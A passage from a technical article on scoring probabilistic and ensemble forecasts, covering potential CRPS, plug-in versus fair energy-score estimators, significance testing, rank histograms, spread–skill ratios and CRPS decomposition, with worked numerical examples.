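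Suppose a model issues the values 10, 20 and 30 on three days, and the outcomes are 0, 2 and 1. The lowest forecast went with the lowest outcome, so it gets a distribution with all its probability on 0 and a CRPS of 0. The other two forecasts are in the wrong order, so the method does best by giving both days the same distribution, with probability one half on 1 and one half on 2. Each of these days has a CRPS of 0.25, and the potential CRPS is the mean over the three days, 0.5/3 = 0.17. A forecaster who put probability one third on each of the three outcomes every day would get 0.44, which is the largest value the potential CRPS can take with these outcomes.

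The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts. Forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 would give the same value as 10, 20 and 30, so a model isn't penalised for using the wrong scale, or for issuing a mean when a median would score better. Gneiting and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes from a skewed distribution that depends on a known weather state. Four forecasters know the state. One reports the state itself, and the others report the mean, the median and the 90% quantile of the outcome. Their RMSEs are 10.00, 7.58, 7.75 and 12.46 respectively, but their potential CRPS is 3.52 in every case because they have the same information.

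They also applied the measure to forecasts for 2020 of sea-level pressure, temperature and wind speed, one to ten days ahead. When all models started from the ECMWF analysis and were scored against it, GraphCast had a lower potential CRPS than Pangu-Weather and the ECMWF model for every variable and lead time. The variables and reference data differed from those in the comparison of lagged ensembles, which nearly tied, but the methods probably also contributed to the different result. The potential CRPS is computed from one forecast per model, with the spread added separately, so GraphCast keeps any advantage it gains from smoothing.

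For the ECMWF model, the potential CRPS was close to the actual mean CRPS of the centre's operational ensemble at the same locations. It was slightly too optimistic one day ahead and too pessimistic at seven and ten days. Gneiting and colleagues had expected errors in both directions. The method fits its distributions to the same outcomes it scores them on, which makes the result look better than a real forecast could. But an operational ensemble contains more information than a single number per day, and this matters more at longer range. They criticise lagged ensembles for a much larger optimistic bias, which they attribute to the members with shorter lead times.

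The match was close at ECMWF, but the two errors may not cancel elsewhere. With few cases, the fit to the outcomes can make a useless model look skilful. In the three-day example, a model that put the days in random order would never score worse than the outcome record's 0.44 and would usually score better. Gneiting and colleagues had about 730 cases at each location and recommend at least several hundred. They also consider it better in principle to announce the measure of error in advance, and they offer the potential CRPS for cases where doing so would treat the competitors unequally.

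The potential CRPS covers one variable at one place and one lead time, so it does not test how a model's errors are related across places or variables. To compare deterministic models by the energy score, an evaluator still has to add simulated error maps to each forecast or use lagged ensembles, whose members are complete weather maps.

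## Estimating the energy score from samples

Simulated error maps and lagged ensembles are finite sets of vectors, as are the forecasts of most weather models. To score them, an evaluator has to estimate the two expectations in the energy score from the members $x_1,\dots,x_M$. The average distance from the members to the outcome $y$ estimates the first expectation. For the distance between two independent draws, two estimates are in common use, and they differ only in the divisor. The plug-in estimator is

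$$\frac1M\sum_{i}\lVert x_i-y\rVert-\frac1{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,$$

and the fair estimator is

$$\frac1M\sum_{i}\lVert x_i-y\rVert-\frac1{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i,j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert.$$

The double sum has $M^2$ terms, but $M$ of them compare a member with itself and are zero. The plug-in estimator includes these zeros in the average, while the fair estimator leaves them out.

### An example by hand

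Suppose the three ensemble members are (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8), and the outcome is (3, 4). Each member is 5 away from the outcome, so the mean distance is 5. The distances between the members are 6, 8 and 10. They add up to 24, so the double sum, which counts each pair twice, is 48.

- The plug-in score is 5 − 48/18 = 2.33.
- The fair score is 5 − 48/12 = 1.00.
- The ensemble mean is (2, 2.67), and as a point forecast it scores its distance from the outcome, 1.67.

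So the ensemble scores worse than its own mean under the plug-in estimator and better under the fair one. With three members, the choice of divisor affects the score more than many real differences between forecasters do.

The fair score is also the average of the fair scores of all pairs of members. A pair's fair score is half the sum of the two members' distances to the outcome, minus half the distance between the members. Here the three pairs score 2, 1 and 0, which average to 1. The pair (6, 0) and (0, 8) scores 0 because the outcome lies halfway between them. By the triangle inequality, no pair can score below zero, so the fair score can't be negative.

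### How much the plug-in estimator adds

Suppose the members are independent draws from a distribution $F$. Two different members are $E\lVert X-X'\rVert$ apart on average, but only a fraction $1-1/M$ of the terms in the double sum compare different members. The plug-in estimator therefore subtracts too little, and its expected value is

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,G)+\frac{1}{2M}E\lVert X-X'\rVert,$$

where $G$ is the distribution of the outcome. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, showed this for the CRPS. The argument is the same for vectors, as scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the manual of a Python package for computing scores, points out.

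The expected energy score of the ideal forecast is $\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert$, so the plug-in estimate from $M$ random members is on average $1+1/M$ times too large. Finite size raises the squared error of an ideal ensemble's mean by the same factor. If the Seattle wind forecast was ideal, its expected energy score of 1.51 metres per second rises to 1.70 when estimated from eight random members.

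For normal distributions, the exact mean used as a point forecast scores √2 times the ideal score. An ideal ensemble of two has an expected plug-in score of 1.5 times the ideal and loses to that point forecast, whereas an ensemble of three scores 1.33 times the ideal and wins. This comparison assumes that the point forecaster knows the true mean. If the point forecast is only the average of the same $M$ members, it has sampling error too, and the ensemble does better on average from two members on:

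| Members | Plug-in score of an ideal normal ensemble, relative to ideal | Score of its mean as a point forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.43 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Ten members from the ideal distribution score about 8% worse than fifty members from the same distribution. Halving the spread of a forecast worsens the score by about as much, so a table of plug-in scores for ensembles of different sizes can easily mislead. If the forecaster issues a formula for the distribution, the evaluator can draw a thousand members, which reduces the excess over the exact score to 0.1%.

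An evaluator can also convert a score from one ensemble size to another. The expected plug-in score with $m$ members is the fair score plus $1/(2m)$ times the average distance between different members. In the example worked by hand, the fair score is 1 and that distance is 8, so the estimated plug-in score for fifty members from the same source is 1 + 8/100 = 1.08. Leutbecher and Baran likewise describe fair scores as the limit of such an adjustment as $m$ grows without bound.

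### The plug-in estimator favours too little spread

The excess is proportional to the distance between draws, so a forecaster can reduce it by drawing the members from a narrower distribution. For normal outcomes and a forecast with the right mean, the expected plug-in score is proportional to

$$\sqrt{1+s^2}-\Bigl(1-\frac1M\Bigr)\frac{s}{\sqrt2},$$

where $s$ is the stated spread relative to the true one. In effect the spread term has a factor of $\tfrac12(1-1/M)$ instead of ½. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014), gives the best spread for the CRPS as 0.38 with two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. The formula gives the same values for the energy score in any number of dimensions, and 0.96 for fifty members.

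The distortion can be even larger for yes-or-no outcomes. Ferro considers an event with a true chance of 25% and a Brier score computed from the share of ensemble members that predict it. With two members, the forecaster gets the best expected score by drawing them from a distribution in which the event never happens. The best distribution gives the event a 17% chance with four members and a 21% chance with eight.

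In practice, the correction often doesn't change the ranking. Ferro gives the mean CRPS of seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France. The plug-in values were 51 and 42 millimetres per month, respectively, and the fair values were 49 and 39. Météo-France scored better on both estimates, and the corrections were small compared with the standard errors of 8.8 and 6.5.

### The ensemble as issued, or the distribution behind it

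The plug-in estimator gives the exact energy score of a forecast that puts probability $1/M$ on each member, so it has no error if the forecaster meant that distribution as the forecast. The fair estimator gives an unbiased estimate of the score of the distribution from which the members were drawn. The choice between them depends on which of these two distributions the evaluator wants to assess.

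scoringrules treats the ensemble as the forecast by default, on the ground that people who make decisions usually have only the members to go on. The manual concedes that this reading gives zero probability to any outcome beyond the highest member, which few forecasters would accept. Ferro thinks the reading is rarely what forecasters intend and prefers to treat the members as a random sample. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), which derives a similar correction for the logarithmic score, recommends correcting when the ensembles differ in size or when the underlying distribution is of interest.

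Leutbecher, in *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, distinguishes the needs of users from those of developers. Users could benefit from ensembles larger than the 50 members that ECMWF ran operationally. Only the plug-in score can measure that benefit, since the fair score removes the effect of ensemble size by design. For an ideal ensemble, going from 50 to 100 members improves the plug-in score by about 1%. Developers testing whether a model change helps can use fewer than ten members, provided they use fair scores and design the ensemble carefully. The plug-in score would be a poor choice for them because, with so few members, it would favour changes that reduce the spread.

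The fair estimator depends on the members being independent draws, so a forecaster who can choose them freely can exploit it. With the outcome (3, 4) and two members at (−1000, 0) and (1000, 0), the fair score is 0.008, which is almost perfect, while the plug-in score is 500. Ferro notes that no score can make a random sample the best choice for someone who is free to pick the members, since the best values can always be worked out from the forecaster's beliefs. Under the plug-in CRPS, for example, the best $M$ values are the quantiles at probabilities $(i-\tfrac12)/M$. For a normal outcome and two members, these are the 25% and 75% quantiles, and their expected score is 13% above the ideal, compared with 50% for two random draws.

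Members can also depend on each other without intent to cheat, for example when a forecasting centre constructs its starting states systematically. Ferro shows that a fair score exists for some kinds of dependence but not for others. To use one, the evaluator must know the dependence beforehand, because a correction estimated from the ensemble being scored is not fair. He considers independence a good approximation for many weather and climate ensembles, since chaotic growth soon scrambles the differences between starting states.

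### When the fair score ignores a member

Suppose that all members but one equal the outcome, and that the last one lies at a distance $D$ from it. The mean distance to the outcome is $D/M$. The last member is also $D$ away from each of the other $M-1$ members, so the spread term of the fair estimator is

$$\frac{2(M-1)D}{2M(M-1)}=\frac DM.$$

The fair score is zero wherever the last member lies. The plug-in score is $D/M^2$, so it does register the stray member.

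Ferro's analysis of yes-or-no outcomes explains why a fair score must have this property, even though it looks like a defect. If an event is rare, a random sample from the true distribution will occasionally contain one member that predicts the event on a day when it doesn't happen. If the score penalised that member, the forecaster would do better by sampling from a distribution in which the event never occurs. The zeros are harmless when many cases are averaged, because the expected score still favours the true distribution.

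They cause more trouble in training, where software repeatedly adjusts a model in whatever direction lowers the score. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), which presents an AI model of the upper ocean and sea ice, works through the fair CRPS with two members. If the outcome lies between them, the score is zero however far away they are, so training does not move either one closer. If both are too high, the score is the error of the nearer member, so training does not correct the farther one.

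Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, met the problem when they trained an AI weather model at ECMWF. Training uses numbers with few digits to save time, which they say can make exact coincidences between members and outcome more likely. Their remedy is the "almost fair" CRPS,

$$\alpha\cdot\text{fair}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{plug-in},$$

with $\alpha=0.95$. A stray member now costs $(1-\alpha)D/M^2$, which is small but always pulls the member back. They trained a coarse version of the model with four members per forecast and a finer one with only two. ECMWF's later work in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) kept the same value of $\alpha$.

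The mixture brings back a little of the plug-in estimator's bias. With two members and $\alpha=0.95$, the bias is as large as that of a plug-in score with 40 members, and the spread that minimizes the expected score for a normal outcome is about 5% too small. This error worsens the expected score by less than 0.1%, which seems a small loss. The same mixture works for the energy score, where the zeros are less common because, with two vectors, the outcome has to lie exactly on the line segment between them.

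### Forecasts with a single member

The fair formula is undefined for $M=1$ because it divides zero by zero, and Ferro shows that no other formula can replace it. For any score of a single value, the forecaster can work out which value has the best expected score. Always issuing that value scores at least as well on average as drawing one at random from the true distribution, so a fair score could not depend on the forecast in any useful way.

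The energy score of a point forecast is its distance to the outcome, so it doesn't need to be estimated from samples. Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, trains deterministic and random models of turbulence on the same scale by using this distance for the deterministic models and the fair estimator with at least two members for the random ones.

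The convention does not suit a single run of a model that produces random samples. If the run is a draw from the ideal distribution, treating it as a point forecast gives an expected score twice that of the distribution itself, as the table above shows for one member. An evaluator needs a second run to learn how good the model's distribution is.

### Computing fewer distances

An ensemble of $M$ members has $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, which is 1,225 for fifty members and about half a million for a thousand. For a single quantity, sorting the members avoids computing most of the pairwise distances. Vectors can't be sorted this way, so the usual way to save time is to compute the distances for only some of the pairs.

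Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, describe two such estimators. One splits the ensemble into halves and pairs each member of the first half with one member of the second, so that the $M/2$ distances are independent. The $K$-band estimator pairs each member with the next $K$ in the list, wrapping around to the start when it reaches the end, which gives $MK$ distances. Both estimators average their distances, so the divisors should be $M/2$ and $MK$. (The paper prints different divisors, which would not give averages.) Neither method compares a member with itself, so both have the same expected value as the fair estimator.

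Fewer pairs mean more sampling noise, but less than one might expect. For independent members of an ideal ensemble, the sampling variance of the estimated score, averaged over outcomes, is proportional to

$$\frac1M+\frac1{4P},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs, provided that every member occurs in equally many of them. The second term is small because much of the noise cancels. A member far from the rest raises the mean distance to the outcome, but it also raises the spread term, which is subtracted.

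| Method, with 1,000 members | Pairs | Sampling variance relative to all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 499,500 | 1.00 |
| $K$-band, $K=10$ | 10,000 | 1.02 |
| $K$-band, $K=1$ | 1,000 | 1.25 |
| Split halves | 500 | 1.50 |

A band of ten thus gives nearly the accuracy of all pairs with 2% of the computation. In their simulations, Ziel and Berk used $K=1$ with up to 16,384 members, where using all pairs would have required 134 million distances per forecast. Split halves may be good enough when scores are averaged over many cases, because most of the variation comes from the outcomes. For a single normal quantity and fifty members, the standard error of the average score is only about 1% larger with split halves than with all pairs. When two similar forecasters are compared on the same outcomes, that variation largely cancels in the difference between their scores, so the extra pairs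 are more useful.

The shortcuts assume that the order of the members carries no information. WeatherBench2, a benchmark for AI weather models, uses only the $M-1$ distances between neighbours in the list to save memory. For the three members in the example worked by hand, the estimate is 1.00 in the order listed there, 1.50 with (0, 0) in the middle, and 0.50 with (0, 8) in the middle. In a random order these errors average out, but if neighbouring members came from similar starting states, the method would consistently understate the spread.

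More coordinates also increase the time and memory needed. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, report a wind-power study with 645 coordinates and 8,760 hourly forecasts of only ten members each. Estimating the average energy score took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores. Calculating the distances can hardly explain this, since it requires only about 300 million subtractions. Drawing the members is a likelier cause, because Pinson and Tastu say that the computation this requires grows with the cube of the number of coordinates. For global maps, memory can be the bottleneck. According to NVIDIA's *energy_score* documentation, fifty members of a map with about a million grid points need some 200 megabytes. Storing the difference maps for every term of the double sum at once would take about 10 gigabytes.

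### What current software computes

Packages differ in their defaults, so a result labelled "energy score" may be either estimate. The last column gives each default's estimate for the example, calculated by hand with straight-line distances.

| Software | Default | Result |
|---|---|---|
| scoringrules (Python) | Plug-in | 2.33 |
| NVIDIA's Earth2Studio | Plug-in, with a fair option | 2.33 |
| scoringRules (R) | Plug-in | 2.33 |
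| WeatherBench2 | Neighbouring members, unbiased | 1.00 |

According to its documentation, *energy_score_multivariate* in the R package scoringutils uses scoringRules for this calculation, so it also gives the plug-in value. pastax, a package for scoring predicted trajectories, uses the fair estimator. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know the estimator and the number of members. Converting one estimate to the other also requires the average distance between members.

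### Comparing averages over many cases

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so evaluators average scores over $N$ cases. When forecasters A and B have predicted the same cases, it is natural to compare them by the difference in their scores on each case, $D_i=S_{A,i}-S_{B,i}$. Difficult cases raise both scores, and taking differences removes much of this shared variation.

Scoring both forecasters on the same cases can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose the outcome is normal with a known mean, and one forecaster gives that mean as a point forecast while the other gives the ideal distribution. With paired differences, the expected gap between their scores reaches twice its standard error after about 4 independent cases. If the forecasters faced separate sets of cases, it would take about 39 each. Smaller faults need far more data even with pairing, and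 a spread that is 10% too small takes nearly a thousand cases.

The Diebold–Mariano test turns the average difference $\bar D$ into a test of whether the two forecasters differ in expected score. Its statistic is

$$\frac{\bar D}{\sqrt{\hat V/N}},\qquad \hat V=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\hat\gamma_k,$$

where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the sample variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences $k$ cases earlier, up to some cutoff $L$. If the expected scores are equal and $N$ is large, the statistic is approximately standard normal, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. Diebold and Mariano devised the test for point forecasts in 1995, but it works with any score. Ziel and Berk recommend it for multivariate forecasts and use it to study how well scores detect a wrong correlation. (Their printed formula omits both the factor $\sqrt N$ and the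 covariances.)

The covariances matter because successive cases are rarely independent. If a forecast for the next 24 hours is issued every hour, consecutive forecasts share 23 of their 24 outcomes. Even without overlap, a spell of unusual weather can favour one forecaster for days. If the correlation between differences is 0.5 from one day to the next, 0.25 over two days and so on, the true variance of $\bar D$ is three times what the formula for independent cases gives. Correcting for this reduces a test statistic of 2.5 to 1.4, which is no longer significant. The test also assumes that the expected difference is constant, which may not hold if one forecaster is better in winter and the other in summer.

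A significance test compares the scores as computed, including any bias from the estimator. With enough cases, fifty members from a distribution will have a significantly better plug-in score than ten members from the same distribution. Comparing the distributions themselves requires fair scores.

### Uncertain cases dominate the average

Averaging gives every case the same weight, but the CRPS and the energy score are in the units of the data, so errors on highly variable cases receive larger penalties. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with two normally distributed outcomes with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The same relative error in the stated spread receives a penalty ten times as large for the more variable outcome.

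Suppose one forecaster is ideal on the variable outcome but issues only a point forecast for the calm one. A second is ideal on the calm outcome but states half the true spread on the variable one. Their average expected CRPS values are 0.322 and 0.333, against 0.310 for an ideal forecaster. The first scores better, despite giving no uncertainty in half of the cases. Bolin and Wallin point out that in spatial data the most isolated stations can dominate a comparison in this way, because predictions there are the least certain.

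They call a score locally scale invariant if a small error, measured relative to the true spread, costs the same at every scale. The logarithmic score has this property. So does their scaled CRPS, which with lower values better is

$$\frac{E|X-y|}{E|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\log E|X-X'|.$$

The scaled CRPS is proper and needs only the two distances that the CRPS already uses. But $E|X-X'|$ is zero for a point forecast, so the scaled CRPS can't be used to compare deterministic and probabilistic forecasters on one scale. It also becomes very large when a forecast with a tiny spread misses. King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, a short account of Bolin and Wallin's paper, notes that the scaled scores are generally not robust to outliers, and that Bolin and Wallin suspect no score can be both robust and locally scale invariant.

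Whether the extra weight on variable cases is a fault depends on the purpose. In Bolin and Wallin's own counterexample, the outcomes are numbers of disease cases in counties of different sizes, and a scale-invariant score would give each person in a small county more influence than a person in a large one. Large errors on windy days also matter more to someone who pays for absolute errors, such as a grid operator buying reserve power.

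To weight cases more evenly, evaluators often use skill scores, which express a forecaster's score relative to a reference forecast's score. Bolin and Wallin warn that these are generally improper. If evaluators divide each score by the reference's score on the same case, outcomes that the reference predicted well get the most weight, and forecasters can improve their score by shifting their forecast towards the reference. Dividing by a scale fixed in advance, as for coordinates with different units, avoids this incentive.

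## Reading calibration and sharpness separately

An average energy score ranks forecasters, but it doesn't show whether any of them should widen their distributions, narrow them or remove a bias. It is misleading to look for that information by reading one of the score's two terms as calibration and the other as sharpness, as some readers do. Yan, Zhan and colleagues (2025), for example, write in *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* that the mean distance from the draws to the outcome measures calibration and that the mean distance between draws measures sharpness.

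### What the two terms measure

Suppose the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Four forecasters know its mean and issue normal distributions centered on it, each with a different standard deviation.

| Stated spread | Mean distance from draws to outcome | Half the mean distance between draws | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
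| 1 (ideal) | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1.66 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The distance to the outcome doesn't measure calibration. The point forecast has the smallest distance of the four forecasts only because its draws don't scatter. The distance between draws depends only on the forecast, as sharpness does, but the score subtracts it, so this term favours less sharp forecasts. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* calls it a "dispersion reward". More scatter improves the score only until the growing distance to the outcome outweighs this reward.

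Comparing the two distances is more informative than reading either one alone. Under an ideal forecast, the outcome $Y$ is distributed like one more draw, so

$$E\lVert X-Y\rVert=E\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

In the table, the ideal forecast's draws are on average 1.13 from the outcome and 1.13 from each other. The narrow forecast's draws are 0.89 from the outcome but only 0.56 from each other, and the wide forecast's are 1.55 from the outcome and 1.88 from each other. Half the average distance between draws is the entropy of the energy score, which is the score a forecaster should expect if the forecast is right. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), Knüppel and co-authors proposed using this entropy to test the calibration of vector forecasts.

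The equality is necessary for an ideal forecast but not sufficient. Suppose an event never happens and a forecaster gives it a 50% chance every day. With the outcomes coded as 0 and 1, the draws are 0.5 from the outcome on average and 0.5 from each other, so this poor forecast passes. The formula for the energy distance explains how. When the two distances are equal, it reduces to

$$D^2(F,G)=E\lVert X-X'\rVert-E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

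which is zero only if the forecast's draws scatter exactly as much as the outcomes do. A wrong forecast can therefore satisfy the equality by being too spread out, and an evaluator who sees one outcome per forecast can't measure the scatter of the outcomes directly.

### The same score for opposite faults

The forecasts with spreads of 0.5 and 1.66 both score 8% above the ideal, but they are miscalibrated in opposite directions. A central 90% interval should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The intervals from the forecast with a spread of 0.5 contain it about 59% of the time, and those from the forecast with a spread of 1.66 about 99%.

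The point forecast is as sharp as possible and has the right mean, but its probabilities are wrong because it gives every event a chance of either 0% or 100%. Its 50%, 90% and 99% intervals are all the same single point, which a continuous outcome almost never equals.

A second score, the logarithmic score, can separate the narrow forecast from the wide one. Yan and colleagues point out that it penalises understated uncertainty more than overstated uncertainty, whereas the energy score does the reverse. Here the expected logarithmic score is 0.81 above the ideal for the narrow forecast and 0.19 above it for the wide one.

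Yan and colleagues built a diagnostic procedure on this difference, for navigation and tracking systems that report their own uncertainty. They first check for bias by dividing out the stated covariance and measuring the energy distance between the resulting errors and their mirror images. Without bias, randomly flipping the signs of the errors should give similar distances. If they find a bias, they subtract the average error. If the direction of the remaining fault is unclear, they scale the stated covariance up and down and see how both scores change. In simulations of six situations, the procedure gave the right diagnosis 80–100% of the time.

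### The rank histogram

Forecasters more often look for such faults in a rank histogram. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, describe how to make one for a single quantity:

1. Count the ensemble members below the outcome and add one. This is the outcome's rank. Break ties at random.
2. Repeat this for many forecasts.
3. Plot how often each of the $M+1$ possible ranks occurs.

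If the ensemble members are 4, 7 and 9 and the outcome is 8, the outcome ranks third of the four values. The histogram of these ranks is flat if the members and the outcome are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the outcome with a member would not change their joint distribution.

When a forecast is given as a formula, the probability integral transform (PIT) takes the place of the rank. The PIT is the forecast's cumulative distribution function evaluated at the outcome. Under an ideal continuous forecast, 10% of the PIT values fall into each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. For the narrow forecast above, 26% fall into the lowest tenth and 26% into the highest, so the histogram is U-shaped. For the wide forecast, each of these shares is 1.7%, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. For the point forecast, half of the values are 0 and half are 1. A forecast that is consistently too high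 or too low produces a sloped histogram.

Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warns that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram and that a U-shape need not mean too little spread. Suppose a forecaster states the correct standard deviation of 1, but a mean that is 1 too high all summer and 1 too low all winter. Over the year, 20% of the PIT values fall into each outer tenth, as if the spread were too small. Separate histograms for summer and winter would slope in opposite directions and reveal the bias.

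Errors can also cancel completely. Suppose the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1 every day, and a forecaster issues a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 on odd days and from 0 to 2 on even days. The PIT values fill the upper half of their range on odd days and the lower half on even days, so the combined histogram is flat. The 90% intervals also contain 90% of the outcomes. Yet every forecast is biased by half a unit and twice as wide as it should be, and the expected CRPS is 0.33, twice the ideal 0.17.

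### Ranking vectors

Vectors have no natural order, so an evaluator must turn each one into a number before ranking them. In the general method that Gneiting and co-authors set out in 2008, the evaluator applies a pre-rank function to the outcome and every member, then ranks the resulting numbers as before. If the members and the outcome are exchangeable, the histogram is flat for any function that treats them all alike, but if they are not, the choice of function determines which faults the histogram shows.

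For the two wind farms, total output is a useful pre-rank. Suppose the farms always move together but the forecaster treats them as independent. Each farm's own histogram is flat. But the true total is always +2 or −2, while half of the forecast's draws have a total of 0, so the outcomes fall only in the outer quarters of the total's histogram.

Several pre-ranks are meant to detect all faults at once. The multivariate rank counts how many of the vectors are no larger than the given one in every coordinate. With many coordinates, hardly any vector is below another in all of them, so most pre-ranks tie, and random tie-breaking flattens the histogram however good or bad the forecast is. The average rank takes the mean of the ranks in the separate coordinates, so biases in opposite directions can cancel. Band depth measures how central a vector is among the others. It separates narrow from wide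 forecasts, but Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, note that it can't distinguish a narrow forecast from a biased one.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen tested these functions on 10,000 simulated series of ten values each, with 50 members per forecast. The true correlation between values $k$ steps apart was $e^{-k/3}$, but the first forecaster used $e^{-k/1.5}$ and the second used $e^{-k/5}$. All marginals were correct, so checks at single time steps would not have revealed either error. The histogram of average ranks was U-shaped for the first forecaster and hump-shaped for the second. (The paper labels the first forecaster's correlation too strong and the second's too weak, but its formula implies the reverse.) When correlation is too weak, highs and lows cancel within each member, so the members' averages vary too little. But the average rank also gives a U-shape when the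 marginals are too narrow, so Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend checking the marginals first and using several pre-ranks.

Allen and colleagues prefer simple functions that each target one property. They measure location by the mean of a vector's coordinates, scale by the variance of those coordinates within the vector, and dependence by the average squared difference between neighbouring coordinates, relative to that variance. In their simulation with ten coordinates, each function detected the fault it was designed for. However, the scale function also responds to errors in correlation, because strongly dependent coordinates vary little within one vector.

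The scale function also detects point forecasts of the mean. If all ten coordinates have mean zero, the point forecast has no variance across its coordinates, so the outcome always gets the highest rank. A location histogram for the same forecast would have half of the outcomes at each end.

The energy score can itself serve as a pre-rank, as Knüppel and co-authors suggested. In Allen and colleagues' simulation, however, its histogram had almost the same shape for every kind of error, with the outcome tending to score higher than the members. A member's score, unlike the outcome's, includes a zero distance to itself, which lowers the score, so even an ideal ensemble would get a sloping histogram. Allen and colleagues suggest that adding the outcome to the ensemble before computing the scores might solve the problem.

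Normal forecasts can also be checked with the squared Mahalanobis distance, the squared error after dividing out the stated covariance. Its average should equal the number of coordinates, but errors in the stated spreads can cancel. If a forecaster states 0.8 times the true spread for one of two independent coordinates and 1.51 times for the other, the average is still about 2. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) therefore examines each variable's PIT as well.

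### The spread–skill ratio

The spread–skill ratio compares an ensemble's stated uncertainty with its actual error. The spread is the square root of the average ensemble variance, computed with divisor $M-1$, and the "skill" is the RMSE of the ensemble mean. Bonev and colleagues and *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI ensemble weather model, correct for the sampling error of the ensemble mean with

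$$\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\cdot\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{RMSE of the ensemble mean}}.$$

The corrected ratio should be about 1. Without the factor, an ideal ensemble of eight would get 0.94 and appear slightly overconfident.

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) instead uses the other correction described earlier, subtracting the average variance divided by $M$ from the squared error. If eight members have the right mean but twice the true spread, subtraction gives a ratio of 2.00 and the factor gives 1.73. Subtraction therefore seems better for measuring how wrong the spread is.

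With the right mean and many members, the ratio is 0.5 for the narrow forecast, 1.66 for the wide one and 0 for the point forecast. *GenCast* warns that bias confounds this reading. A forecast whose mean is off by 0.75 true standard deviations and whose spread is 1.25 times the truth has a ratio of 1. Its rank histogram would show the problem, because 20% of the outcomes would fall in one outer tenth and 1% in the other. The forecaster who alternates between two uniform distributions also gets a ratio of 1, so neither the ratio nor the rank histogram reveals that fault. *Lost in Latent Space* (2025) calls a ratio of 1 necessary but not sufficient for a perfect forecast.

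The ratio averages over all cases, so it also doesn't show whether the spread is larger on days when larger errors are likely. In the earlier example with true standard deviations of 1 and 3, a forecaster who always states a standard deviation of √5 gets a ratio of 1. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examines this separately by comparing the correlation between spread and error with its theoretical limit. The comparison uses that limit because even a perfect forecaster's correlation is well below 1. In this example, the correlation between the true standard deviation and the absolute error is 0.51. The paper examined temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra River. Statistical correction made the relation between spread and error as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but it also removed some of the information that the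 varying spread could have provided.

### Measuring sharpness

Once forecasters have passed the calibration checks, an evaluator can compare their sharpness. For one quantity, the average width of the 90% intervals is enough. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) lists several measures for vectors, including the root mean square distance of the members from their mean and a measure based on the determinant of the covariance matrix. These two can disagree because only the determinant depends on correlation. It shrinks as correlation grows and reaches zero when all the probability lies on a line, however long the line is.

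Syrjänen proposes a measure of sharpness that depends only on how unequal the probabilities are. Suppose a forecast divides its probability equally between two of the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its sharpness is 2/3 on a scale from 0 to 1, whichever two values those are. The energy score's second term, half the mean distance between draws from the forecast, is 0.25 if the values are 1 and 2 and 0.75 if they are 1 and 4. Syrjänen's measure suits a user who wants to know how many possibilities remain, while the distance is more useful when larger differences between outcomes matter more.

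### Splitting the mean score

There is a way to separate calibration from information within a score, but it requires comparing three mean scores on the same cases. Allan Murphy introduced it for the Brier score in 1973, and Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, apply it to the CRPS:

$$\text{mean score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

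Uncertainty is the mean score from issuing the overall distribution of outcomes every time. To find miscalibration and discrimination, the evaluator replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that occurred when that forecast was issued. Miscalibration is how much this recalibration improves the mean score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the overall distribution.

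In the earlier example, the daily mean $\mu$ is normal with variance 1, and the outcome is normal around $\mu$ with variance 1. The uncertainty is 0.798 for every forecaster.

| Forecast | Mean CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 |
| Right mean, 0.5 times the true spread | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.234 |
| Right mean, 1.66 times the true spread | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.234 |
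| Point forecast of $\mu$ | 0.798 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
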